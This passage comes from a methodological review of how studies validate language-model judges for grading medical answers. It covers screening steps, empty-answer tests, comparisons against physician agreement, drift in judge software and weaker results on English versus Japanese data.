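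Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, passed the second step on six of the seven qualities, and the third step flagged no judge. The screening also found that some answers from one coaching model broke off early, which was not apparent from the raw scores.

The first step can rule out a judge outright, because a judge that gives every answer the same score is useless whatever experts think. The other steps are weaker. DeShong and colleagues keep a judge if the interval for its difference from the commercial pair includes zero, which they point out means only that they detected no difference. A smaller sample makes this test easier to pass, as it does the second condition in Zhao and colleagues' rule. It also makes the bias check easier to pass, and that check can miss a modest preference.

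The screen can also penalize a judge for being right when the others are wrong. In this study, one commercial judge flagged invented facts that none of the other four reported. DeShong and colleagues list this as a problem the screening found. It may be one, but without an expert nobody can tell whether that judge was wrong or the other four missed something. The team proposes expert grading as the last stage but has not yet carried it out.

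Gumus used a test that needs no second judge. Every criterion was sent to the judge with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On the first run, the judge marked the penalty for refusing to answer as met for 14 of 30 questions because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. After Gumus reworded the criterion, all 745 criteria passed. This test can reveal a fault in the judge without a physician's review, but passing it is little evidence of how the judge handles real answers.

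### What the stricter procedures have in common

| Study | Physician-marked material | Standard for the judge | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | 77 answers, 997 criteria | Close to the best candidate, with physicians' agreement as a reference line | No Qwen answers, though Qwen is the judge |
| Zhao and colleagues | 159 answers, 1,296 criteria | Level with individual physicians | One answering model, one kind of question |
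| Gumus | 52 answers, not yet marked | Higher macro-F1 of two judges | No physician scores yet |
| Bokov and colleagues | Apparently about 12 cases | Smallest average error | No physician yardstick, very few scores |
| DeShong and colleagues | None | Agreement like that between commercial judges | No expert scores |

No single study uses all the better practices, but they recur across studies and can be combined. One is using a sample that covers the whole range of quality. Gumus chose such a sample deliberately, while in JHealthBench-L the labels happened to split almost evenly between "met" and "not met", unlike those in HealthBench.

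Another practice is to report both kinds of error, the bad answers a judge passes and the good ones it fails. Zhao and colleagues published the F1 score for each label separately, which makes it possible to work out the three missed critical errors. Most of these studies also measure the judge against the agreement between physicians, or plan to.

The judge must also stay the same after it is validated. Hisada et al. and Gumus both record the exact model and settings, but the surrounding software can change. The program that ran Gumus's models updated itself during the study and changed a default setting for the agents between two runs. Replacing the judge has larger effects. Gumus cites WellnessBench, a benchmark of health conversations with adolescents, where a new judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

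A judge also needs to be checked again for a new task or language, because one that scores above the physician baseline on one set of answers can fall below it on another. Some of the consultations in JHealthBench-L also have public HealthBench verdicts from other physicians, so Hisada and colleagues could test judges on the English originals. There the judges reached a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 between those physicians, whereas every judge had scored above the physician baseline in Japanese. The two tests differ in more than language, because the English verdicts cover other criteria and nobody settled the physicians' disagreements.
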